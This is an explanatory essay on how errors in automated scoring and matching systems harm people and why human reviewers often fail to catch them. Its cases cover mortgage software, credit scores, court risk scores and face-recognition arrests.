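In Gibbs Law Group's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2019), borrowers who sued the bank alleged that it had discovered one of the errors in 2015 and hidden it from regulators to avoid a larger penalty. They also alleged that the government had offered mortgage companies free software for the same calculation. If so, the bank could have run that software alongside its own and investigated every case in which the results differed, without waiting for an employee to become suspicious.

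One of the plaintiffs, Debora Granja, began asking for a modification in 2010, after her husband lost his job. According to the complaint, the bank's representatives first told her she would easily qualify. They repeatedly asked her to resend documents, and around 2012 they told her she did not qualify. The bank foreclosed, and her three daughters had to change schools. The bank admitted the error in a letter that reached her former husband in September 2018.

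If this account is accurate, the first representatives she spoke to were right and the software was wrong. But their opinion was informal, and each call reached a different employee, so no single employee could have noticed that the final answer contradicted what colleagues had told her.

The letters typically came with a check for around $15,000. Shaak reports in *Class Action Lawsuit Argues Wells Fargo Needs to Do More for Consumers* that settlements of the lawsuit eventually totaled $40.3 million. Money can compensate for lost equity, but families could not return to houses the bank had sold years earlier.

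The CFPB also says that between July 2013 and September 2018, Wells Fargo wrongly identified about 190 borrowers as dead and so did not consider them for a type of modification that required no application. A phone call would have exposed the mistake, but these borrowers had not applied for anything, so they received no refusal that might have prompted them to call.

### When the wrong score comes from outside

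A lender can test its own software, but it has less control over a score it buys. In 2022, the credit bureau Equifax sent US lenders wrong scores because of what it called a "coding issue". The fault lasted from March 17 to April 6, according to Equifax's *Credit Scores*. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) traces it to a change on an old computer platform that Equifax already planned to replace. The change made the platform miscalculate some of the figures used in scores.

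KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers* (2022) reports that the fault affected millions of people. An unnamed source told National Mortgage Professional that about 12% of scores may have been wrong. Equifax said that fewer than 300,000 consumers' scores shifted by 25 points or more, and that a shift did not necessarily change a lender's decision. In its advice to consumers, Equifax said that only a small number may have received a different decision.

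A shift in an applicant's score changes the lender's decision only if it moves the score across the lender's cut-off. Suppose a lender requires 660 points. A drop of 25 points would cause an applicant whose correct score is 670 to be refused. An applicant whose correct score is 750 would still be approved, although the lender might charge a higher interest rate. If 300,000 people with scores spread evenly between 500 and 800 each lost 25 points, about 25,000 would fall below the cut-off. This figure is only illustrative, since scores are not evenly spread and the shifts were not all the same, but it shows that a small share of the people affected could still be a large number of refusals.

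A loan officer who received a score of 645 had no obvious reason to suspect that it should have been 670. Both are ordinary scores, and officers can't realistically recalculate them by hand. An officer might have noticed a conflict with another bureau's score, but bureaus often disagree slightly because they hold different records. The lender as a whole had a better chance of catching the error, because it could compare that week's Equifax scores with those from the previous month.

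Equifax was still telling lenders about the problem in late May, about seven weeks after it fixed the fault. On August 2, it issued the public statement reported in *Equifax provided inaccurate credit scores for millions of consumers seeking loans* (Singhal, 2022). Lawmakers complained in a letter published by Senator Warren's office that Equifax had not given lenders or consumers full information. Equifax told people who suspected they had been wrongly refused to contact the lender, even though the lender had relied on Equifax for the score. By August, that advice came too late to help someone who had lost a house in March very much.

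### Missing supervision and failed supervision

Sometimes wrong decisions get past staff because the lender has not asked anyone to check them. In 2025, Hamburg's data protection regulator fined a financial company €492,000 over credit card applications that its software had refused. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025) reports that the applicants had good credit and that the company made the decisions without human oversight. When applicants asked for the reasons, the company did not explain them adequately.

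The regulator fined the company for those inadequate explanations but reduced the fine because the company cooperated. Since the fine was for the explanations, it doesn't establish that each refusal was wrong. But as in Pell's case, no employee had formed a view of the application that the company could explain. European law restricts decisions made solely by automated means, and the EU's highest court has held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

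A lender can also review individual applications without testing the model used to assess them. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender that used AI in its underwriting. Her office alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for unfair effects on particular groups. One model used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which her office said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The settlement resolved the allegations without a trial.

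Missing supervision and failed supervision need different remedies. A company that refuses people automatically can start by giving somebody the time, information and authority to review the refusals. That would not have been enough at Wells Fargo, where employees reviewed the fault in 2013 and reached the wrong conclusion. The bank needed a better test of the software and somebody independent to confirm that the correction had worked.

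The same bank can have both problems. In the process HIIG describes, an analyst can misread a yellow case, and a wrong red may never be reviewed by a person. A bank's claim that experienced analysts review its decisions may be true of the yellow cases even if nobody checks most of its refusals.

### Can bankers correct a biased recommendation?

Adding a reviewer may not help much when the error is a systematic bias. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested this by asking about 1,400 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some recommendations came from a system programmed to be fair, and others from a system without that safeguard.

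In *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the EU Policy Lab found that professionals followed a biased AI system as often as a fair one, so human review did not reliably remove the system's bias. The professionals' decisions showed less gender bias when they used the fair system, but their own prejudices still influenced the results.

Supervisors who can recognize biased advice should reject it more often than fair advice. Equal rejection rates suggest that the professionals either didn't notice the difference or didn't act on it. They may still have caught some unfair recommendations, because even a biased system can give sound advice about many applicants. They could also have rejected a few unfair recommendations from one system and a similar number of good ones from the other.

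Interviews and workshops after the experiment suggest that inattention was only part of the problem. Participants often put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that staff need clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A banker who believes her job is to minimize defaults may notice that a refusal is unfair and let it stand. Training her to detect bias would not change that decision unless her employer also made fairness part of her job.

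Even a banker who wanted to correct the bias would rarely have the time or data to compare enough similar applicants to find it.

### What a fair-lending team can find

US banks employ specialists to make that comparison. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how lenders test for discrimination. Every interviewee who worked at an institution covered by the fair-lending laws described a dedicated unit for this work.

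The team usually begins by ranking each model by risk. It examines models that approve loans or set interest rates more closely than those with little direct effect on customers. It then checks each model's variables for protected characteristics, such as race or sex, and for proxies, which are variables correlated closely enough with a protected characteristic to stand in for it. One regulator described lists of red variables that a model may not use, yellow ones that need further analysis, and green ones with a clear connection to creditworthiness.

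For the riskiest models, the team also tests for disparate impact, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule disproportionately disadvantages a protected group. Lenders vary widely in how they test and in how hard they look for a less discriminatory model that would serve the same purpose.

A lender's model might use the default rate at an applicant's college. One applicant has a steady income and small debts, but her college has a high default rate, so the model estimates her chance of repaying at 88%. The lender requires more than 90%. Her loan officer checks the file and finds that every figure is correct, and the code works as designed. With no error to fix, the officer would seem to be doing her a favor by approving the loan.

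A fair-lending team can examine the rule itself. In an invented example, the team finds that the lender refuses 30% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants. It removes the college variable and runs all the applications again. The refusal rates are now 23% and 20%, and the model predicts defaults almost as well as before. The team has found a practical alternative that a reviewer could not have found from any single file. The remaining gap might have other causes, which would need separate investigation.

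This kind of testing, like a quarterly audit, would miss a single bad entry such as Pell's car loan. It might also have missed the fault at Wells Fargo, because a test that compares groups won't detect a mistake that harms all of them at a similar rate. Somebody had to compare the software's calculation with the correct formula to find that fault.

Fair-lending law has an advantage over a system that depends on complaints, because financial regulators can examine a bank without any sign of wrongdoing. US employment regulators act almost entirely after somebody complains. Black and colleagues found that these bank examinations were the main reason lenders did the work. Examinations matter for errors like the one at Wells Fargo, since borrowers can't complain about a calculation they have never seen.

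But examinations don't guarantee good oversight either. According to the borrowers' complaint against Wells Fargo, the bank promised regulators better testing in 2011, and the OCC found in 2015 that it had not kept the promise. The interviews also leave some doubt about how well fair-lending teams perform. Black and colleagues contacted more than 100 people, partly through their own professional networks, and those who agreed to talk may work at more conscientious lenders. The researchers also found that a team's practical influence often depends on how it handles competing business interests and legal uncertainty.

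That uncertainty has grown since the interviews. The CFPB has removed liability for disparate impact from its main regulation on equal credit, although courts have consistently read the underlying law as prohibiting disparate impact. If examiners stop asking about it, some lenders will probably test for it less. The rules also apply to companies that provide credit directly but not to vendors of credit scores, so a bank's fair-lending team may have to judge a score's effects without being able to inspect how the vendor produced it.

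## What happens when a judge or parole board receives a wrong risk score?

Courts and parole boards rely on risk scores that somebody else calculated, often without seeing how. A score that is too high may keep a person in jail needlessly for months, while one that is too low may lead to the release of someone who then hurts another person.

### How a risk score is made

Most risk scores are fairly simple sums. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, found that most tools rely on traditional statistics and that machine learning is still rare. Developers take the records of past defendants, measure how closely facts such as age and criminal history correlate with later arrests, and give each fact a weight.

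The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many American courts consult when deciding who stays in jail before trial, uses nine facts about a defendant. On its scale for the risk of a new arrest, being under 23 adds 2 points, a felony conviction adds 1 and an earlier jail or prison sentence adds 2. A 20-year-old with one felony conviction, a past jail sentence and nothing else that adds points has a total of 5, which the PSA converts to a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. If a clerk overlooks the jail sentence, the total falls to 3 points, which converts to a score of 3.

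Judges often see a category or recommendation alongside the risk score, or in place of it. In San Francisco, local officials wrote separate rules that turn the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) score into advice on release. According to California Policy Lab's *Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in San Francisco*, these rules call for closer supervision or advise against release when the defendant faces certain charges.

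People also have to choose where "high risk" begins, and the cutoff varies between tools. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a 2026 report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), compares tools used by the country's probation service. For OxRec, "high" starts at a 50% chance of committing any new offense, or a 30% chance of a violent one. For the STATIC-99R, which covers men accused or convicted of sexual offenses, "high" starts at 19.6%, and staff see only the word "high".

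A risk score can be wrong because somebody entered a false fact or the software used a faulty formula, in which case recalculating it properly would give a different result. A correctly calculated score can still be a misprediction, as when a man with a low score kills someone.

Existing tools are only moderately good at distinguishing defendants who go on to offend or miss court from those who don't. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools. In pairs with one defendant from each group, the tools gave the defendant who went on to offend or miss court the higher risk score between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

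### Why most "high risk" labels for violence are false alarms

Violence is especially hard to predict because few defendants commit any before trial. In most places, 2% to 5% are arrested for a violent felony during that period, according to Pollanen's *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026).

Suppose a court sees 10,000 defendants, of whom 300 (3%) would be arrested for a violent felony if released. The court's tool labels 40% of those 300 and 10% of the rest "high risk". These rates are close to what Pollanen calculated for COMPAS, a widely used commercial tool.

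| | Would be arrested for violence | Would not be | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High risk" | 120 | 970 | 1,090 |
| No such label | 180 | 8,730 | 8,910 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Only 120 of the 1,090 labels are correct, or about one in nine. The tool also misses 180 of the 300 people it was meant to identify. For half of its labels to be correct, it would have to label violent defendants at about 32 times the rate of harmless ones. The lender's reviewer needed the same ratio because her errors were just as rare. Pollanen estimates that current tools achieve a ratio between two and six.

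Restating the scores as more accurate percentages would not help, because the tool would still rank the defendants in the same order. Predicting a more common outcome would make the label right more often. If 25% of defendants were going to be arrested for any offense, a label with the same 40% and 10% rates would be right for 57% of the defendants who received it.

The 3% figure comes from people whom judges released, and those they kept in jail may be more dangerous. But even if the true share were 6%, only about one label in five would be correct.

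A defendant labeled high risk has an 11% chance of being arrested for violence, which is still nearly four times the average defendant's. That may well justify weekly check-ins, but it is a much weaker reason for jail, and a judge who takes "high risk" to mean "probably violent" has badly misread the label. Pollanen suggests printing the one-in-nine figure on the report itself.

False alarms also differ by race. Using COMPAS records from Broward County, Florida, Pollanen found that the tool labeled 14.2% of Black defendants high risk for violence when they were not later arrested for it, compared with 4.9% of white defendants. One possible reason is that heavier policing gives harmless people longer records, though Pollanen does not claim that these data prove it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that when groups have different arrest rates, no ordinary tool can equalize both the rate of false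 alarms and the share of labels that turn out to be right. Arrest rates also don't establish how the groups behave. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) points out that there are reliable data on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes.

### A high score in New York

In 2016, New York's parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez from the Eastern Correctional Facility despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. In a 2017 article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the lawyer Rebecca Wexler blamed his high COMPAS score.

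Rodríguez worked out that one of the inputs, the answer to a question about disciplinary problems in prison, was wrong. But the company that makes COMPAS treats the weights as a trade secret, so he couldn't show how much the answer had raised his score. When he returned to the board the next year, the score was the same, and he had to argue for release in spite of it. The board agreed this time, and he left prison in May 2017.

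In most cases in earlier sections, the supervisor failed to notice an error, but here the person affected had already found the error. The prison could have fixed it by correcting the answer and running the program again, without anyone revealing the weights. Huang and Grote propose this remedy for bad data in general.

A corrected score might not have freed Rodríguez in 2016, since New York's board often denies parole to people with low scores. For *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*, the Vera Institute, a criminal justice research group, read 168 transcripts of hearings where the board denied parole. In 85% of them, the prisoner had low COMPAS scores for violence and arrest. The sample was not representative and contained only denials, so it can't show how much weight the board gives to scores overall. But if high scores reduce prisoners' chances of release and low scores barely improve them,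 scoring errors will mostly prolong imprisonment.

American courts have given defendants only a limited right to examine their scores. The leading case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. A judge who mentioned Eric Loomis's COMPAS score had sentenced him to six years in prison, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score without knowing how the program calculated it. The court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records used to calculate the score, and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it.

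The court did limit how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely in the community. Reports that contain a score must include a warning to the judge that the weights are secret, the score is based on group data, nobody had tested the tool on Wisconsin's population, and some studies suggest it may rate minority offenders as higher risk than it should.

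A judge who reads these warnings learns to be cautious but not which scores are wrong. The court relied on defendants' right to check the inputs. That right is of little use if nobody has to recalculate the score when a defendant finds a mistake, and checking his own inputs didn't help Rodríguez.

### A low score in San Francisco

On July 11, 2017, Judge Sharon Reardon of the San Francisco Superior Court had to decide whether to keep 19-year-old Lamonte Mims in jail. Police had arrested him a week earlier for gun possession while he was on probation for a felony. He had also served three months in jail, KPBS (2017) reported. The PSA led to a recommendation to release him with regular check-ins, and Reardon followed it. Five days later, according to police, Mims took part in the robbery and murder of 71-year-old Ed French at the Twin Peaks viewpoint.

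ABC7 News traced the recommendation to the form's ninth question, which asked whether Mims had served time before. The answer on the form was no, but it should have been yes. The head of the agency that prepared the score wrote to the city's judges that the agency would not have recommended release if the form had been correct. The District Attorney's Office also said that staff had failed to enter the jail term, according to *When Government Rules by Software, Citizens Are Left in the Dark*, a Wired article reprinted by TRAILS.

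Many accounts of the case omit that the Sheriff's Department later contradicted this explanation. An update to KQED's *Bail or Jail?* reports that department spokeswoman Eileen Hirst said officials had rerun the numbers several times and found no error in the calculation. She also pointed out that the judge could have overruled the recommendation. If Hirst is right, the algorithm mispredicted the risk, and a more careful clerk would not have prevented the release.

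Outsiders could not easily settle the question. The PSA's developer had published the formula, but its contract with San Francisco barred the court from disclosing any information about the tool. The developer said it no longer required this secrecy, but the court had not changed the contract.

If the form was wrong, the judge, the prosecutor and the defense lawyer all had a chance to notice, because they met with the staff who presented the score. Mims was accused of violating his probation, so he had a criminal record, and that might have prompted somebody to ask whether he had already been to jail. French's sister complained that nobody had opposed the release. ABC7 reported that the earlier conviction was in San Mateo, a neighboring county, which may have made it easier to miss.

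Prosecutors told KQED that 6% of the defendants released based on the PSA over 15 months had committed a new crime. They thought this compared well with money bail, but the city did not track people released on bail.

### Seven years of swapped formulas

Errors in a risk tool used by the Dutch probation service affected far more people. The service's staff advise prosecutors and judges on suspects and convicted offenders, and they use the tool, OxRec, in every case. OxRec uses thirteen characteristics, such as age and drug use, to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend within two years. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that the software had contained errors since the service introduced it in 2018.

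The worst coding error swapped the formula for prisoners with the one for people who had not been in prison, which made prisoners' risk scores too low and everyone else's too high. The software also used a weight of 0.512 for drug problems instead of the published 0.571. Apart from these coding errors, it treated everyone, including people with a severe mental illness, as having none.

The inspectors ran simulations to see how much the errors mattered:

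| Type of reoffending | Correct category | Category too low | Category too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any offense | 78.8% | 14.4% | 6.7% |
| Violent offense | 94.2% | 4.2% | 1.7% |

The simulations covered every possible combination of inputs, so the error rates among real people may have been somewhat different. If they were similar, about 9,000 of the 43,500 assessments each year put someone in the wrong risk category for general reoffending.

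A probation officer could hardly have spotted this error from one file. When the tool underestimated someone's chance of reoffending, the error averaged about five percentage points, and 34% looks as plausible as 39%. The screen also did not show how much each answer contributed to the score. But OxRec's formula was public, so the service could have worked through a few cases by hand and compared the results with the software's.

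The service expected its staff to use their own judgment, which, according to the training material, OxRec could not replace. But staff also heard in a training podcast that their judgment alone was about as reliable as a coin toss. Some of the five employees the inspectors interviewed said they gave OxRec as much weight as their own view, and that it sometimes decided doubtful cases.

In 2023 and 2024, the officers' conclusions matched OxRec's 78% of the time and differed in the other 22%. That 22% is close to the share of wrong categories, but the figures don't show whether the officers changed the wrong ones. If they departed from right and wrong categories equally often, they corrected at most 22% of the wrong ones and rejected 22% of the correct ones.

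The inspectors reported their first findings in July 2025, but the service did not pause OxRec until February 12, 2026. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering* (van Bruggen, 2026), the state secretary for justice, Claudia van Bruggen, told parliament that the service had needed the time to prepare new working methods. She also said that nobody can now establish whether the faults changed the service's advice, let alone any sentence, because the advice always rested on human judgment that nobody can reconstruct.

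She is probably right about the sentences, but her answer means that the human check that was supposed to protect people from a bad score has made it impossible for them to prove that the score harmed them. The service could still run the corrected formula on its data from past assessments and tell the people whose category changes. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, the Dutch justice ministry, intends to bring OxRec back once the service has fixed it.

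### When the police keep the score

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate whether a man who has attacked his partner will do it again. An officer answers 35 questions, and the program assigns a risk level that helps determine how much protection the woman gets. Officers can overrule the result, but officials told the New York Times in 2024 that officers accept it about 95% of the time.

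The newspaper described the case of Lobna Hemid, who went to the police near Madrid in January 2022 after her husband beat her with a piece of broken furniture. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the officer accepted the rating. She went home without further protection, and seven weeks later her husband killed her. The newspaper also found that, of 98 women whose killings Spanish authorities had reviewed, VioGén had rated 55 at low or negligible risk.

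Hemid's case seems to have been a misprediction, since nobody has reported a wrong input or a coding fault. The 55 killings don't show how often VioGén is wrong, because if most women receive a low rating, many of those killed will have had one, even if each woman with that rating faces a small risk. But a low rating does more harm when it also reduces a woman's protection, and an officer who almost never changes ratings is unlikely to correct a wrong one.

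An acceptance rate of 95% doesn't prove automation bias, because the officer who answers the questions has much the same information as the program and may simply agree with it. To find out whether officers defer to the rating, researchers would have to record each officer's own judgment before the officer saw the rating.

### What judges do with scores

Judges seem more independent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomized trial of a risk score in a working court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges received the PSA's recommendation in only some of them. When they had it, they followed it 70% of the time, but they made about as many mistakes in both directions as without it. Some of that 70% must be cases where the judge would have decided the same way anyway.

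Judges might have done worse by following the recommendations more often. A later analysis of the trial found that relying on the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges' decisions did. A trial of this size can't rule out a small benefit from the score, and other tools may do better.

Laboratory experiments have found somewhat larger effects on the accuracy of people's predictions. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) asked members of the public to predict whether defendants would be arrested again or miss court. Participants who saw a risk score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the score alone. They could not reliably tell when the score or their own predictions were wrong. The score also led them to raise their estimates more for Black defendants and lower them more for white defendants, so a tool that applied the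 same formula to everyone still produced unequal treatment. The participants worked from short descriptions and had no responsibility for a real person, so the results are limited evidence about how judges behave.

It is hard to measure whether judges improve on the score when they override it, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Economists get around this by comparing strict and lenient judges who are randomly assigned similar cases. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have jailed, so economists can observe how such defendants behave when free.

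Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang used this approach to study 62 judges who could override a pretrial algorithm. In a 2023 version of their paper, they reported that about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these did no better than chance. The other 10% did better, but they were only about six people, so their habits are weak evidence at best. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the successful judges were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of how a defendant will behave.

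As in the lending example, overrides based on such weak evidence can easily add more mistakes than they remove.

Judges without an algorithm have similar weaknesses. In New York City, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a predicted 75% risk of misconduct at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. The judges seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, and so to be too lenient with high-risk people accused of minor offenses. The researchers estimated that a good algorithm could cut misconduct, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people.

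A judge can have good reason to disagree with a risk score at sentencing, since the judge may also consider how serious the crime was and what punishment the offender deserves. In Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that when judges departed from an algorithm's advice, they were more lenient with some defendants than others, depending on age, marital status and employment. But Black defendants tended to get longer sentences than the advice implied, which is hard to justify on any of these grounds. The advice also influenced judges less over time.

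Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that little evidence shows judges relying too heavily on risk scores. This may be true of American judges, who have their own authority and hear from both sides. The conclusion is less reassuring about a probation officer who has to justify every departure from the tool, or a tired police officer.

### The cases that fit no rule

A study of bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, shows what a court would lose by removing judges from the decision, even if most of them can't improve on a good algorithm. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates on whether to release people accused of misdemeanors without requiring cash bail. It tests whether a simple set of rules could reproduce those decisions, but doesn't study how magistrates use risk scores.

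For each magistrate, the researchers built every short series of yes-or-no questions that predicted the magistrate's decisions about as well as the best series did. They called a case unexplainable if every one of these series predicted the decision incorrectly. About 18% of all cases were unexplainable, with the share ranging from 2% to 33% across magistrates.

The researchers then read the paperwork for 100 of the unexplainable cases. Each involved a mistake on a form, charges in another county, or a detail that the magistrate knew but the court's data did not include. One defendant had missed a court date because he was in custody somewhere else. Two other men were both charged with assaulting a family member, but one assault was much more brutal.

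These cases are a good argument for keeping a person in the process. An algorithm with the same data would count the first man's missed court date against him and treat the two assaults as equivalent. Someone has to hear the explanation or read the police report, and have the power to act on it. Manchanda and colleagues also stress recourse, since a defendant with a false entry in his file needs a person who can correct it.

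The evidence supports having people check a risk score when they can learn facts that are missing from the data. The magistrates could add something because they learned such facts at a hearing. A judge who reviews the same score and record again doesn't have that advantage.

The finding also has limits. The magistrates wrote their own explanations, and a plausible reason on a form may not be what decided the case, or a good reason for jailing someone. "Unexplainable" means only that the models failed to predict the decision, so the 18% is not an estimate of how often an algorithm would need correcting. Human judgment was also unfair in its own way, since different magistrates reached the same decision in similar cases only about 55% of the time. A defendant's freedom therefore depended a good deal on who was on duty.

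### The mistake a judge never hears about

When a released defendant commits a violent crime, the judge may well hear about it, as Reardon presumably did within days. But nothing reveals the mistake when a judge detains somebody who would have done no harm, because the person commits no crime in jail and the decision looks sensible.

Suppose the judges in the earlier example detain all 1,090 defendants labeled "high risk" and release the rest. They prevent 120 violent arrests and needlessly detain 970 people, but they can't tell which detainees would have been arrested for violence. They will hear only about the 180 people they released whom police later arrest for violence. Every mistake they see will be a release, so they will learn to detain more people, even if they are already detaining far too many.

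The policy leads to 970 needless detentions, about eight for every violent arrest it prevents, so it makes sense only if the violence is at least eight times as bad as a needless detention. Most people would probably accept eight needless weekends in jail to prevent one murder, but would find it much harder to accept eight needless detentions of several months to prevent one fight. During those months, a defendant may lose a job and feel pressure to plead guilty just to get out. Pollanen cites an analysis by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who concluded that detention is justified only when the risk is well above 50%.

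Defendants whom some judges would release and others would jail may be even less dangerous. Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang studied this group and, according to Pollanen, found that releasing them raised violent crime by about half a percentage point, or roughly one additional crime for every 200 people released.

A murder is far worse than a needless detention, and French had no say in the decision that may have led to his death. But the state itself inflicts detention on people who may have done nothing to deserve it, and it detains many people for every killing it prevents. A court that looks only at visible failures will underestimate this harm.

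A court that assigns cases to judges at random can estimate how many detentions prevented no violence. Suppose one judge jails 30 of every 100 defendants and another jails 20, but the two groups of defendants commit about the same amount of violence. Then most of the first judge's ten extra detentions probably prevented no violence, though nobody can say which ones.

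## Do the same failures appear in policing, public benefits and war?

A judge who jails a harmless defendant may never learn of the mistake. Someone arrested for another person's crime has a better chance of exposing the mistake, because bank records or witnesses may show where they were. Some Americans have cleared their names this way after face-recognition software wrongly linked them to a crime. Welfare agencies in Michigan and Australia falsely accused far more people after removing employees from most of the decisions.

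### What a face search returns

A detective with a picture of an unknown suspect can upload it to face-recognition software, which compares the face with photos in a database, such as driver's licenses or mugshots, and ranks the most similar ones. Somebody in the database always looks most like the suspect, even if the suspect's own photo isn't there. Many systems hide results below a minimum similarity score, but a look-alike can score above the minimum.

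Police departments therefore often treat the result as a lead, a reason to investigate someone but not proof that they committed the crime. If a database held 10 million photos and the software wrongly flagged one in every million people, each search would produce about ten innocent candidates. Even if the software also flagged the culprit, a candidate picked at random would have only a one-in-eleven chance of being the right person.

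Looking harder at the photos doesn't help much, because everyone on the list resembles the suspect. A loan officer who reads the same faulty file as the algorithm has a similar problem. Finding out where the candidates were is far more useful. If only 1% of the people in the database were in town that day, we would expect an average of just 0.1 of the ten innocent candidates to have been there, so a candidate who was in town is about 91% likely to be the culprit.

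Montgomery County, Maryland, jailed Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma for months over a false match, although she had never been to Maryland before her arrest. The ACLU of Maryland (2026), which represents her, argued in a letter to the county's police chief that a search followed only by a visual comparison is "categorically insufficient" grounds for an arrest.

A photo lineup can have the same weakness. If the software matched someone because he looks like the person on camera, a witness may well pick him too. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* calls the combination of a face search and a lineup a recipe for misidentification. In Detroit, a carjacking victim picked Porcha Woodruff from a lineup after a face search had led police to her. A federal judge dismissed her lawsuit in August 2025, and her lawyer planned to appeal, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Detroit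 police no longer arrest people based on a face match alone, or on a lineup that followed from one.

### The arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio

Alain Vizcay Osorio went to jail in 2024 after a detective in Florence, Kentucky, used face recognition to identify him as the man who had tried to cash a fraudulent check. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, when Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank at the time. He then sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

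ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Osorio's lawsuit accuses Kilmer of relying on the match alone and not adequately verifying Osorio's identity. Florence's police policy treats a match as a lead, not as proof of identity. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. The most obvious missing check was Osorio's whereabouts, since evidence of where he was later ended the case against him, but no court has yet decided how easily Kilmer could have found that evidence beforehand.

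In November 2026, US District Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He wrote that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". For now, he also rejected Kilmer's claim to the immunity that often protects officials, so Kilmer may be held personally liable for the arrest.

When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides whether it would amount to a violation of the law. The ruling therefore establishes, at least in this court, that an arrest made the way Osorio describes would be unlawful, but not that Kilmer skipped the checks.

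Meredith also saw "good reason" to believe that the judge would not have approved the arrest warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. A judge who signs a warrant is a second supervisor but depends on the detective's description of the evidence. If the application presents a face match as an identification, the judge has little reason to ask how many candidates were on the list.

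Defense lawyers made the same point in *Ohio v. Tolbert*. A brief published by NACDL, the national association of criminal defense lawyers, argues that a search result can't serve as a positive identification. It defends a court's decision to exclude evidence on the ground that the detective's warrant application contained intentional or reckless false statements.

### The arrest of Angela Lipps

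Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a city she says she had never visited. Fargo police have admitted several mistakes, so more of the facts are settled in her case than in Osorio's.

In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars. Police in West Fargo, a separate city with a similar case, ran suspects' fake IDs through their own face-recognition software, which pointed to Lipps. They shared the result with Fargo police, who had asked for it. Fargo police chief Dave Zibolski said his detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance photos to the state's face-recognition service (MPR News, *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026). He added that the photo on a fake ID may not show the person using it.

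The software may therefore have worked correctly. If the fraudsters had put a picture of Lipps on the card, even a perfect search would have returned her name, although she was innocent. If the picture showed someone else who looked like her, the match was wrong. Either way, the detectives treated a match to the photo on the card as if it identified the person in the bank.

Two more supervisors could have stopped the case. The county prosecutor's office reviewed it, and a judge found probable cause for an arrest. Fargo's next police chief cited both approvals in a statement to Fox News (*Facial recognition error wrongfully imprisons grandmother*). But the prosecutor and the judge relied on what the detectives had gathered, so their approvals added much less protection than independent reviews would have. Three independent reviewers who each caught 60% of errors would together miss only about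 6%.

West Fargo's police had the same match but charged nobody because they did not have enough evidence. The two departments differed in how much they thought the match proved.

US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She faced eight felony charges and spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota. FindLaw attributes the long wait to her attempt to contest extradition, which was the main form of recourse open to her.

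Nobody told the detectives when Angela Lipps reached the jail in Fargo. In KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026), Zibolski said that they could have resolved the matter sooner if they had known. Her public defender eventually obtained bank records from before her arrest that placed her in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles away, and these led to her release on December 24. By then she had lost her home, her car and her dog because she couldn't pay her bills.

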